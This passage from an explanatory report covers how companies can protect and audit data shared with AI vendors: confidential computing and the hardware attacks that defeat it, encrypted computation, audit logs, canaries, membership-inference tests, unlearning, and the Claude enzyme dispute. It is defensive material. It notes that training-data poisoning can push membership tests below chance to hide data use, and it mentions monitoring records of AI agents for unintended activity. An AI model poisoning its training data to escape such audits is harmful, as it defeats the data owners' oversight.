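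Private fine-tuning of a public model loses much less accuracy. In 2022, Yu and colleagues fine-tuned a model on almost 400,000 sentence pairs and reached 87.8% accuracy, compared with 90.2% without privacy. But their $\varepsilon$ was 6.7, which lets the observer's belief rise to 99.9%. In practice such training often leaks far less than this worst case, but relying on that means trusting tests of actual leakage instead of the guarantee.

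None of this hides tickets from whoever does the training, because the training program must calculate the gradients from the original text. This also doesn't help when a vendor's model has to answer a question about a particular ticket.

### Confidential computing

Encryption normally stops protecting data once a program starts to work on it, because the program needs readable text. An administrator who controls the machine can then read it from memory. Confidential computing keeps the memory encrypted with a key that stays inside the processor. If the payroll company wants to process tickets on a vendor's machine in this way, the steps are:

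1. The machine starts, and the processor calculates a hash of the firmware, operating system and program as they load. Engineers call this hash a measurement.
2. The processor signs a report containing the measurement, which is the attestation. The payroll company checks that the signature traces back to the chip's maker, that the report is fresh and that the measurement matches a version it has approved.
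3. The company's key service releases the key for the tickets, encrypted so that only the program named in the report can open it.
4. The program decrypts the tickets inside the protected memory, runs the model and encrypts the answers.
5. The program erases the keys and the text, and the machine clears its memory when it shuts down.

Attestation shows which program is running but not whether that program handles data as promised. If the approved version writes every ticket to an outside log, attestation will still succeed. An independent reviewer has to read the source code and confirm that it produces the measured program.

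Large models run on graphics processors (GPUs), so the GPU also has to prove its identity, and data sent to it has to be encrypted. Nvidia has offered both features since the H100. Chrapek and colleagues (2025) measured a 4% to 8% loss in throughput for language models on that GPU, and the loss shrank with larger batches and longer inputs. To make up for this loss, a vendor would need roughly four to nine extra machines for every hundred, which is cheap compared with most of the alternatives.

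Apple's Private Cloud Compute, in service since 2024, uses a related design on Apple's own chips to handle AI requests that are too demanding for a phone. The phone encrypts each request so that only servers running publicly logged software can read it. Apple publishes that software for outside researchers to inspect, gives its administrators no way to log in to a running server, and designed the servers to delete the request after answering. Users still have to trust Apple's hardware, but changing the software secretly would be hard.

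### Attacks on the hardware

Hardware protection of data in use is weakest against an attacker with physical access to the machine. In autumn 2025 three academic teams published attacks called Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail. Each used a device placed between the processor and its memory, which cost about $50 for the cheapest attack and under $1,000 for the others. Together they defeated protections from both Intel and AMD. TEE.fail worked with the current generation of memory and extracted keys that sign attestation reports. An attacker with such a key can make an unprotected machine look protected, which also undermines trust in the GPUs attached to it.

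Intel and AMD replied that these products are not meant to stop attacks requiring physical access to the memory, and referred customers to physical security measures. This position is consistent with their technical documents, but it fits less well with the industry's marketing of confidential computing as protection from the machine's operator, who has physical access.

Some attacks need no physical access. In January 2026, researchers at the German institute CISPA published StackWarp, an attack that lets someone who controls a host's software interfere with programs that AMD's protection should isolate. AMD has issued updates. Because attestation reports include firmware versions, the payroll company can refuse to release keys to machines that lack the updates.

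Confidential computing therefore protects best against a vendor's remote administrators and intruders who break in over the network, as they did at Fireworks. How well it protects against the operator depends on where the machine is kept. A large cloud provider with guards and cameras would find it hard to tamper with thousands of machines unnoticed, while the anonymous owner of a rented GPU could tamper with it at home unnoticed. The company should ask where the machine is, and not accept a valid attestation report as an answer.

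### Computing on data that nobody can read

Homomorphic encryption is one of several methods that don't require trust in any one machine. It lets the vendor calculate on encrypted data without decrypting it. The payroll company sends encrypted wages, the vendor adds them up, and only the company can decrypt the total. Sums take fairly little compute, but language models are much harder to run this way because they include many steps that are neither additions nor multiplications. THOR, a system from 2024, needed about ten minutes on one GPU to process 128 tokens with BERT-base, a model with about 110 million weights. The payroll assistant has over 70 times as many weights.

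Multiparty computation splits each secret between several servers. Suppose two employees earn €4,500 and €3,900 a month.

| | Server A | Server B | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| First wage | 7,213 | −2,713 | 4,500 |
| Second wage | 1,150 | 2,750 | 3,900 |
| Total | 8,363 | 37 | 8,400 |

Each server adds up its own column, and the two results together give the total wage bill. Real systems choose the shares so that one column alone reveals nothing about the wages. The servers must exchange messages to multiply numbers, and a language model needs billions of multiplications. In 2023, PUMA, a three-server system, took about five minutes to produce one token with a model of seven billion weights. At that rate, a 200-token reply would have taken about 17 hours. Newer systems are faster, though probably not fast enough for a support chat.

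Federated learning is far more practical but protects less. Each participant trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends only the changed weights to a coordinator, which averages them and returns the result. Five payroll companies could train a shared assistant this way without exchanging tickets. Sending a full model of eight billion weights takes 16 gigabytes per round, while sending an adapter with 0.8% as many weights takes about 130 megabytes. But researchers have reconstructed training examples from such weight updates. Participants can hide their individual updates by using multiparty computation to add them up. They can also clip the updates and add noise for differential privacy.

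| Method | Who sees the tickets | Cost | What remains exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homomorphic encryption | Only the holder of the key | Very heavy calculation | Size and timing of requests; the answer, to whoever decrypts it |
| Multiparty computation | No single server | Heavy traffic between servers, run by separate organisations | Everything, if enough servers collude |
| Federated learning | Each participant sees its own | Ordinary training plus the exchange of updates | Updates, unless protected; whatever the final model memorised |

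The first two are of little use to the payroll company for its support assistant. They suit small calculations between organisations that are not allowed to share data, such as two banks checking for fraudsters they have in common.

### Encryption and custody of the keys

Ordinary encryption costs almost nothing, and vendors generally offer it for data in transit (on the network) and at rest (in storage). Encryption at rest protects data if someone steals a disk, but it does little against stolen credentials, because the storage service decrypts a file for any account with permission to read it. It could not have protected Uber's licence images once the intruder was using Fireworks' login.

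How well encryption at rest protects shared data depends partly on who holds the keys. If the vendor holds them, an intruder with enough access to the vendor's systems can use them too. Many cloud providers let a customer control a key inside the provider's key service, so that the customer can see each use and withdraw the key. Withdrawing it makes every copy encrypted with it unreadable, including backups, and is often the quickest way to delete data at a vendor. A customer can also keep the key in its own system and have the vendor request it for each use. This gives the customer the most control, but an outage at the customer then stops the vendor's service, and losing the key makes the data permanently unreadable.

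In all these arrangements, the vendor can read tickets while it processes them, unless it uses one of the methods above. It can also keep a readable copy, so withdrawing the key blocks access only to data that is still encrypted.

The security of encryption in transit has recently become less certain. In a joint statement on 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) disclosed that researchers at each company, while testing unreleased models, had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies reported the weaknesses to the US government but are withholding their methods. They do not consider the weaknesses an immediate threat to the public, and the findings do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, newer methods designed to withstand quantum computers. Both companies now plan to move their own systems to these standards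 by the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now.

Neither company named the affected algorithms. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) quotes the technology chief of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, who called the discovery new and valid and said it affects algorithms currently in use. In *NSA Urging Rapid Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, Schneier (2026) infers that the problem lies in elliptic curves, which browsers and servers use to agree on a key. He bases this on an NSA list of algorithms to look for. He later added that a source had told him of a break in P-256, a widely used curve. That is unconfirmed, and Schneier stresses that cryptographers call an algorithm broken even when it is only weaker than expected. If P-256 is broken, confidential computing is affected too, because Intel's attestation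 reports use signatures based on that curve.

A weakness that nobody can exploit yet still matters today. The NSA warns that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to decrypt later. Suppose the company needs $m$ years to change its encryption, its data must stay secret for $s$ years, and someone will be able to break the old encryption in $b$ years. The last tickets sent under the old encryption are at risk if

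$$m + s > b$$

With $m = 1$, $s = 10$ and $b = 8$, an eavesdropper who records those tickets could read them three years too early. Nobody knows $b$, and this month's news is a reason to assume a smaller value. Changing the encryption protects only future traffic, because the company cannot recall what has already been recorded. Health details should be the first to move to the new standards or, better, never leave the company, because the chef cannot change his medical history the way the bakery can close a bank account.

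Schneier was surprised by the NSA's advice because the post-quantum algorithms are newer and cryptographers have studied them less. A hybrid connection addresses much of this concern by combining an old method with a new one, so an attacker has to break both. One such hybrid is widely available, and according to commentary that Schneier quotes, the NSA now accepts it despite its earlier recommendations.

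The payroll company can start by listing which vendor connections still use only the old methods and asking each vendor when it will upgrade. It should also check new purchases. *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption for national security systems* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports the agency's warning that some equipment bought today may be impossible to secure later.

| Threat | Most useful method | Main weakness |
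|---|---|---|
| An intruder or employee reads tickets stored at a vendor | Minimisation and redaction before sending | Missed names and unusual details |
| A trained model reveals one customer's records | Differential privacy, with all of a customer's records counted as one | Loss of accuracy, especially with little data |
| A vendor's remote administrator reads memory during processing | Confidential computing with attestation | Physical access to the machine; dishonest approved software |
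| A vendor must calculate a simple total without seeing the inputs | Homomorphic encryption | Too slow for large models |
| Several organisations want one result but may not pool their data | Federated learning for models, multiparty computation for small calculations | Leaks through updates; collusion |
| Someone steals a disk or backup | Encryption at rest, with keys stored elsewhere | No help against valid credentials |
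| Someone records traffic to read years later | Hybrid or post-quantum encryption in transit | No help for traffic already recorded |

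## Auditing what a vendor did with the data

Redaction and encryption limit what a vendor can read, but the payroll company still has to find out what the vendor did with the tickets it could read. A contract may give the company the right to audit the vendor, but the auditor will need evidence, and the kind of evidence depends on the question.

| Question | Evidence that can answer it | What the evidence can miss |
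|---|---|---|
| Who opened the data? | Access logs | Anything done with copies outside the logged store |
| Did it leave the vendor? | Canary records, decoy credentials | A thief who never uses what he took |
| Did it train a model? | Tests with random canaries, records of training data | Filtered or paraphrased text; models that nobody outside can query |
| Did the vendor delete it? | Destroyed keys, storage records, tests of the model | Copies that nobody listed |

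Answering one audit question rarely answers another. For example, a labelling firm has to read every ticket in its batch, so its access log looks the same whether it only labelled the tickets or also trained a model on them.

### Who opened the data

A useful log entry records the time, the person or program, the credential, the action, the exact object, the amount of data, the source network and whether the system allowed the request. If twenty labellers share one service account, the vendor has to add each labeller's name, because the company sees only the account. Refused requests also belong in the log, since a run of refusals may mean somebody is trying a stolen key. The entry should give the ticket's number but not its text, so that the log doesn't become another copy of the customers' data.

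The payroll company should hold its own copy of the log. An intruder with administrator rights at the vendor can edit the vendor's copy, and the vendor may delete old entries before anyone discovers a breach. Ideally, the data stays in a store the company controls, so the company writes the log itself. Once the vendor copies a ticket to its own machines, only the vendor can log what happens to that copy.

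A hash chain makes later edits to a log visible. Each entry $e_i$ gets a hash that also depends on the hash before it:

$$h_i = H(h_{i-1}, e_i)$$

Suppose someone at the vendor tries to hide a large download by changing 9,000 to 90 in the second entry. The table uses made-up hashes.

| Entry | Original hash | Hash after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Service account reads 410 tickets | 5be0a914 | 5be0a914 |
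| 2. Service account reads 9,000 tickets | c73d02f8 | **1f96e4ab** |
| 3. Labeller 17 reads ticket 48213 | 08a1b76e | **d240c95d** |
| 4. Labeller 17 logs out | e95f3c20 | **7ab81e36** |

The edit changes every later hash, but whoever controls the log can recompute them all, and the new chain will look consistent. The vendor therefore has to send the company the latest hash at regular intervals, say every hour. If the company already holds e95f3c20, the edited chain no longer matches. Stuart Haber and Scott Stornetta proposed linking records this way in the early 1990s, and a company they founded later printed a weekly hash in the New York Times, where nobody could quietly change it.

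The chain covers only events that were logged, so an administrator can switch logging off, copy the tickets and switch logging back on without breaking it. The company is more likely to notice if it can compare logs from two systems. For example, its own store might record 9,000 reads when the vendor's job records account for only 8,600, leaving 400 to be explained.

A log is useful during a theft only if software checks it. Suppose the labelling firm's credential normally reads 400 tickets a day, with a standard deviation of 50. The company could raise an alarm if either of these is true:

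- a request comes from a network that the credential has not used in the past 60 days
- the day's total exceeds $400 + 4 \times 50 = 600$ tickets

This rule would cover the gap at Uber, where alerts did not go off because the thief used the vendor's own credentials. But an intruder working from the vendor's machines would pass the location check and could take 200 extra tickets on an ordinary day without triggering an alarm. At that rate, copying an archive of 60,000 tickets would take 300 days. If the software keeps recalculating the average, the theft would also slowly raise the threshold, so a person should approve any change to the threshold.

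Reviewing records after an incident can cost far more than checking them as they arrive. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Ran a Biology Lab for Months* (2026) mentions that OpenAI puts the cost of reviewing 50 petabytes of records for unintended activity by its agents at more than $500,000 a day.

### Whether the data left

Logs cannot track a file once somebody has copied it, but a canary record can sometimes reveal that the copy has leaked. The payroll company invents a customer with an email address that appears nowhere else and puts the record among the real ones. If mail arrives at that address, or the record turns up in a stolen collection for sale, the data has leaked. Each vendor should get a different invented customer, so that the company can tell whose copy leaked.

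A decoy credential can reveal misuse faster. It looks like a key to the ticket archive but opens nothing, and the system raises an alarm when anyone tries it. A decoy among the traces that Cursor kept for Fireworks might have revealed that theft as soon as the intruder tried the key. False alarms are rare because no legitimate program uses the key, though a security scanner or a curious employee may try it.

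Canary records reveal a theft only if the thief takes at least one and then does something the company can observe. With 20 canaries spread evenly through the archive, a thief who copies a random 1% of the records has an 18% chance of taking at least one. With 200 canaries the chance is 87%, but the company then has to keep 200 false customers out of its real payroll runs. Reading the tickets for business secrets triggers no alert, nor does holding them for two years before selling them. A careful thief may also recognise common decoys from their format.

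Redaction can also remove the canary, because a company that replaces names and email addresses before sending tickets will replace the invented customer's as well. The canary then has to be an odd but plausible detail in the text, which the company can recognise in a leaked file but which won't trigger an alert. A canary that turns up shows which copy leaked, but not when it was taken or by whom, so the investigator has to return to the access log.

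### Why a low loss is weak evidence of training

A model usually predicts text from its training data better than similar text that was not in it. Engineers measure this with the loss, a score that is low when the model gave high probability to the words that came next. A membership inference test uses these differences to judge whether a particular record was in the training data. Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016), in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, trained a second model to recognise how a target model responds to records from its training data. They needed only the target's predictions, and showed that models trained through commercial services from Google and Amazon could be vulnerable. One of their datasets consisted of hospital discharge records.

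A low loss on a ticket is not enough to accuse the vendor of training on it, because the ticket may just be easy to predict, as most polite requests for a payslip are. The payroll company would also need to know what the loss would have been if the vendor had left that ticket out of training. *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (Zhang, Das and colleagues, 2024) argues that nobody can find this out for a large commercial model, because the training set is secret and training another model costs too much. The company therefore can't put a limit on the false positive rate, the chance of accusing a vendor that never used the data.

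Researchers have tried several substitutes for the missing comparison. Many use text written after the model's training ended, which cannot have been in its training data. But newer text differs in other ways. The payroll company's tickets from 2024 mention that year's tax forms, and a model trained on public web pages from 2024 will predict them better than tickets from 2026, even if it was trained on neither set of tickets. According to Zhang and colleagues, correcting for such differences leaves a test that detects little and applies to few cases.

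Another substitute is an unpublished draft of the same text. This is a closer match, but publishing the final version changes what other people write. For example, a model may learn a newspaper article's phrases from websites that quoted it, without being trained on the article itself.

Even a well-matched set of comparison texts can mislead. Zhang and colleagues imagine a model that was not trained on the target text. Because of randomness in training, its loss on that text is either 0 or 1, with equal probability, while its loss on every comparison text is always 1. An accuser who treats any loss below 0.5 as proof of training would find no false positives among the comparison texts, but would have a 50% chance of wrongly concluding that the model was trained on the target.

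Auditing is even harder with customer-support data because so many tickets are alike. Rezaei and Liu (2022), in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, found that membership inference tests frequently count a record as training data when it merely resembles a training record. In their example, an auditor presents such a test to a judge, and the accused company can discredit the auditor by showing how often the test is wrong about similar records.

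The test is still unreliable if close matches also count as training data. *What Really is a Member?* (Mangaokar, Hooda et al., 2025) shows that someone who poisons the training data can make the test give the wrong answer for a chosen record even under this looser definition. The paper's method pushed the accuracy of existing tests well below chance. Because the vendor chooses the training data, it would be well placed to poison it if it wanted to hide its use of the tickets.

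### A test with a known error rate

Zhang and colleagues avoid the problem by preparing the comparison before the vendor sees the data. The payroll company picks a number at random from 1,000,000 possibilities and puts it in a ticket, for example "my reference is 482913". Once the vendor has a new model, the company measures the model's loss on that number and on the other 999,999, each with the same surrounding words, and ranks all the numbers from lowest to highest loss.

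If the model was not trained on the ticket, its ranking has nothing to do with the company's draw. Every number was equally likely to be the planted one, and only $k$ of them can occupy the best $k$ places. The chance that the planted number is among those $k$ is therefore

$$\text{FPR} \le \frac{k}{|\mathcal{X}|}$$

where $|\mathcal{X}|$ is the number of candidates. If the planted number ranks first, the chance of this without training is one in a million. If it is merely among the best 1,000, the chance is one in a thousand. The company needs to know nothing about the rest of the training data.

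The company has to draw the number at random, so it can't use an existing customer number. It also has to prove that it chose the number beforehand, for instance by depositing it with a lawyer, because otherwise it could look up the number the model ranks highest and claim to have planted that one. Each vendor should get its own number, which must not appear anywhere else. If the model wasn't trained on the number, the chance of this result is one in a million. That is not the chance that the vendor is innocent, because the number would also rank first if a subprocessor leaked the ticket to a website and the vendor's model learned it there.

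The company can avoid taking a million measurements by comparing the planted number with 9,999 others drawn at random. The planted number would then have a one-in-10,000 chance of ranking first by luck. A bigger obstacle is that many services do not reveal the probabilities needed to calculate a loss.

If the company can see only the model's text answers, it could plant a number in each of 40 tickets. For each ticket, it draws two numbers and tosses a coin to decide which to plant. Later, it asks the model to pick the more likely number in each pair. A model that was not trained on the tickets has a 50% chance of picking the planted number in any pair, and would get 32 or more right only about once in 11,000 tests.

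Zhang and colleagues accept two other kinds of proof. One is a model reproducing a long passage that it could hardly have written by chance. For the other, the owner watermarks the data by altering it in a subtle, randomly chosen pattern, and later tests the model for that pattern.

### Recent experiments with canaries and watermarks

The test limits false accusations, but a guilty vendor's model may not rank the planted number highly. *Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026) found that, in fine-tuned models, a canary that appeared only a few times very late in training could leave a stronger trace than one repeated much more often earlier. Adding new canaries could also change the measurement for existing ones. A vendor that trained on the payroll company's tickets early in a long run might therefore pass the test.

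The same paper examines masked context, the part of a training example that the model reads but is not trained to reproduce. In a support dialogue, the masked context is normally the customer's message, and the model learns to write the reply. The payroll company should probably plant numbers in the replies as well.

Watermarks spread the signal over a whole dataset. *Dataset Watermarking with Provable Black-Box Detection* (2026) describes one that an owner can detect by querying the model, with a proven limit on false positives. The method reliably detected fine-tuning on watermarked data in tests with four base models and three datasets. The signal could also survive when the trainer used only part of the data or lightly edited the text.

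A single payroll company may supply only a tiny part of a vendor's training data. *SLIM* (2026) is designed for data owners in this position, who can change only their own small contribution. The owner plants a few carefully written variants of a text, which create a small zone of confusion in a model trained on them, and then queries the vendor's model to check for that confusion. This method is close to data poisoning, though its purpose is defensive, so the company should get permission in the contract and make sure that the planted text cannot mislead the vendor's other customers.

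Canaries are harder to detect after paraphrasing, because a model that rewrites the tickets may drop exact numbers. *Subtle Injection for Ground-truth Inference of LLM Training Data* (2026) proposes five kinds of canary, including some that steer a text's topic. It reports an AUC above 0.86 with full paraphrasing. AUC is the chance that the test scores a model trained on the data higher than one that was not, so 0.5 is guessing.

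An AUC of 0.86 is impressive for rewritten text but weak support for an accusation. If the scores of innocent and guilty vendors follow bell curves of equal width, a test that wrongly accuses 1% of innocent vendors catches only about 21% of guilty ones. The paper takes its estimates of how well each kind of canary works from earlier studies of membership inference, so its figures may not apply to a particular vendor's model.

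Some membership tests, which check whether a model was trained on particular data, can be run only by the model's trainer. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) combines many experiments in a single training run and finds distinct differences in how well several of these tests work. One of them adds random noise to the model's internal representation of selected text during training, which a vendor's customer cannot do.

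Ordinary data cleaning can stop a canary from working, even if the vendor isn't trying to cheat. Filters delete repeated passages, and a privacy tool may well remove a six-digit reference number. No outside test works on a model that the vendor uses only internally, for example to sort other customers' tickets. To check such a model, the company needs access to the vendor's training records or a court order requiring the vendor to run the test.

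The company can measure how much a negative result is worth by fine-tuning its own model on the same tickets and counting how often the test succeeds. Suppose it detects training 60% of the time, almost never gives a false alarm, and the company initially thinks there is a 20% chance that the vendor trained on its data. After a negative result, that chance falls to

$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.4}{0.2 \times 0.4 + 0.8} \approx 9\%$$

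The company should be less suspicious than before, but the test has not cleared the vendor.

### Whether the vendor deleted it

Destroying the encryption key is the cleanest way to delete stored data. If the payroll company holds the only copy of the key, it can destroy the key itself, but if the vendor managed the key, the company has to trust that nobody kept a spare. In either case, copies that the vendor has already decrypted stay readable.

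Storage records cover other copies of the data if the vendor knows about them. A good deletion record identifies each file by number and hash, gives the time of deletion and the date when the last backup expires, and covers subprocessors. The company can compare this record with its own list of what it sent, but it cannot check for a copy on an engineer's laptop or in a folder made for an investigation. Fireworks, for example, still had a copy of Notion's dataset after Notion deleted its files there.

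Neither method removes what a model has learned. The most convincing remedy is to retrain the model without the tickets, and a signed list of the new training data can support the claim that they were left out. Machine unlearning tries to avoid the expense of retraining by adjusting the existing weights so that the model behaves as if it had never seen certain records. *Towards Reliable Forgetting* (2025), a survey of ways to check whether unlearning worked, divides them into tests of the model's behaviour and tests of its internal parameters.

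Behavioural tests have a weakness: the company under audit supplies the answers. *Rethinking the Verification of Machine Unlearning* (2026) makes this point and proposes examining the model's internal calculations as it processes the deleted records. An ordinary update also changes those calculations, so the auditor has to compare them with the calculations for records the vendor was allowed to keep, and look for a change specific to the deleted ones. The vendor could still show the auditor one model and serve another, unless attestation ties the audited weights to the running service.

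*Auditable Unlearning for LLMs* (2026) tested eleven unlearning methods on models of three sizes. No method met all four goals: forgetting the data, preserving the model's other abilities, resisting membership inference, and giving the user checkable evidence. The last two conflict, because a signal that proves which records the vendor removed also reveals that those records were once in the training data. The paper's solution gives auditors an internal signal and hides it from ordinary users.

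This largely worked in the tests, but it has a drawback for the customer. The auditor compares the original model with the altered one, so the vendor must keep the original, which still contains the tickets, until the audit is over. The vendor also creates the signal deliberately, so an auditor should treat it as evidence that the vendor ran the procedure and test separately whether the tickets can still be extracted.

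| Evidence of deletion | What it can establish | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Destroyed key | Nobody can read files still encrypted with it | Decrypted copies, a spare key |
| Storage records | The vendor reports deleting the listed files | Unlisted copies |
| Retraining with a signed data list | The new model did not use the tickets, if the list is accurate | The old model and its checkpoints |
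| Machine unlearning | The model responds differently to the deleted tickets | Traces that the tests did not look for |

It is hard for a company to prove that a vendor has deleted its data, because the company would have to search every place where the data could be. One surviving file disproves the vendor's claim, but an auditor who finds no copies on 500 machines can't rule out a copy on a machine they didn't search. The auditor can become more confident that no copy remains by checking how data moves through the vendor's systems and how many of those systems allow exports. The conclusion still won't be certain, and it depends on the vendor having shown the auditor everything.

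### The dispute over Claude's enzyme discovery

A disagreement in biology shows what happens when outsiders have almost none of this evidence. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (September 2026) reported a discovery in the DNA of viruses that infect bacteria. About 950 Claude agents searched DNA databases for 21 hours and picked out a known family of enzymes that sits beside a long row of repeated DNA. The layout resembles part of CRISPR, the bacterial system behind a well-known gene-editing tool. Anthropic named the new system ART and does not yet know what it does.

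Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, recognised it. His team had studied the same enzymes for four years without publishing the work. According to Bot Mutiny, which draws on a New York Times story, the team regularly used Anthropic's models to write code and draft manuscripts, and shared unpublished information with Claude. Mestre said the team had known about the repeats for more than a year. He was concerned that "this information was used to train future versions of the models". *Un biólogo español también sospecha que la IA le ha robado* (Martínez Ron, 2026) reports that Mestre plans to stop using Claude.

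Anthropic replied that it knew of no earlier publication describing ART, that Claude "was also not trained on any user transcripts", and that its molecular biology team has no access to them. According to Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026), Mestre does not accuse the company of deliberately taking his work and concedes that he cannot prove it. He thinks it more likely that the search relied on more existing knowledge and human guidance than Anthropic's account suggests.

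Two groups could easily have noticed the same row of repeats independently, so the similarity between the two findings does not show how it arose. Others could search the databases, and earlier studies had already identified the enzyme. Seth Shipman, a bioengineer at the Gladstone Institutes, told the Times that "many of us know about these systems".

Anthropic has published some evidence about the search itself in *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, by Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues. The paper cites session transcripts in which Claude examines the DNA directly and recognises the unusual repeats, and it links this behaviour to internal signals in the Mythos 5 model that respond to repeated DNA. This evidence supports Anthropic's account of how the agents came across the pattern. It is little help in judging what the model was trained on, because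 a model that had learned from somebody's notes that such repeats were interesting might examine the same DNA and single out the same row.

An outsider would need several things that are not public:

- Dated copies of the Copenhagen drafts, for a neutral biologist to compare with Anthropic's paper. Recul points out that nobody outside can yet make this comparison.
- The settings of the accounts that the team used. In 2025 Anthropic changed its consumer terms to allow training on the chats of users who permit it, so its statement cannot be checked against those terms alone.
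- The access log for the team's conversations, preferably with hashes that someone outside Anthropic has held since before the dispute.
- A signed list of the data used to train the model, which an independent auditor could search for the team's text.
- The agents' instructions and complete transcripts, to see how much direction people gave.

The auditor could also repeat the search with a model trained before the team's first relevant conversation. If the older model found the same repeats, the team's chats were not needed for the discovery. Failure would prove little, since newer models are better at most things.

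A link in Claude between the enzymes and "jumbotrons", the team's nickname for them, would be weak evidence, because nobody drew the nickname at random from a list of equally likely names. The enzymes come from unusually large viruses called jumbo phages, so a model might guess the nickname. A random string in each draft would have allowed the ranking test, provided that Anthropic supplied the losses or answered enough questions about pairs of strings.

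The public evidence gives no good reason to conclude that Anthropic used the Copenhagen team's work. Anthropic's denial is specific, but it rests on records that only Anthropic can inspect. Before sharing unpublished results with an AI vendor, researchers can prepare for such a dispute by depositing a dated copy with a third party and planting random strings in the drafts.
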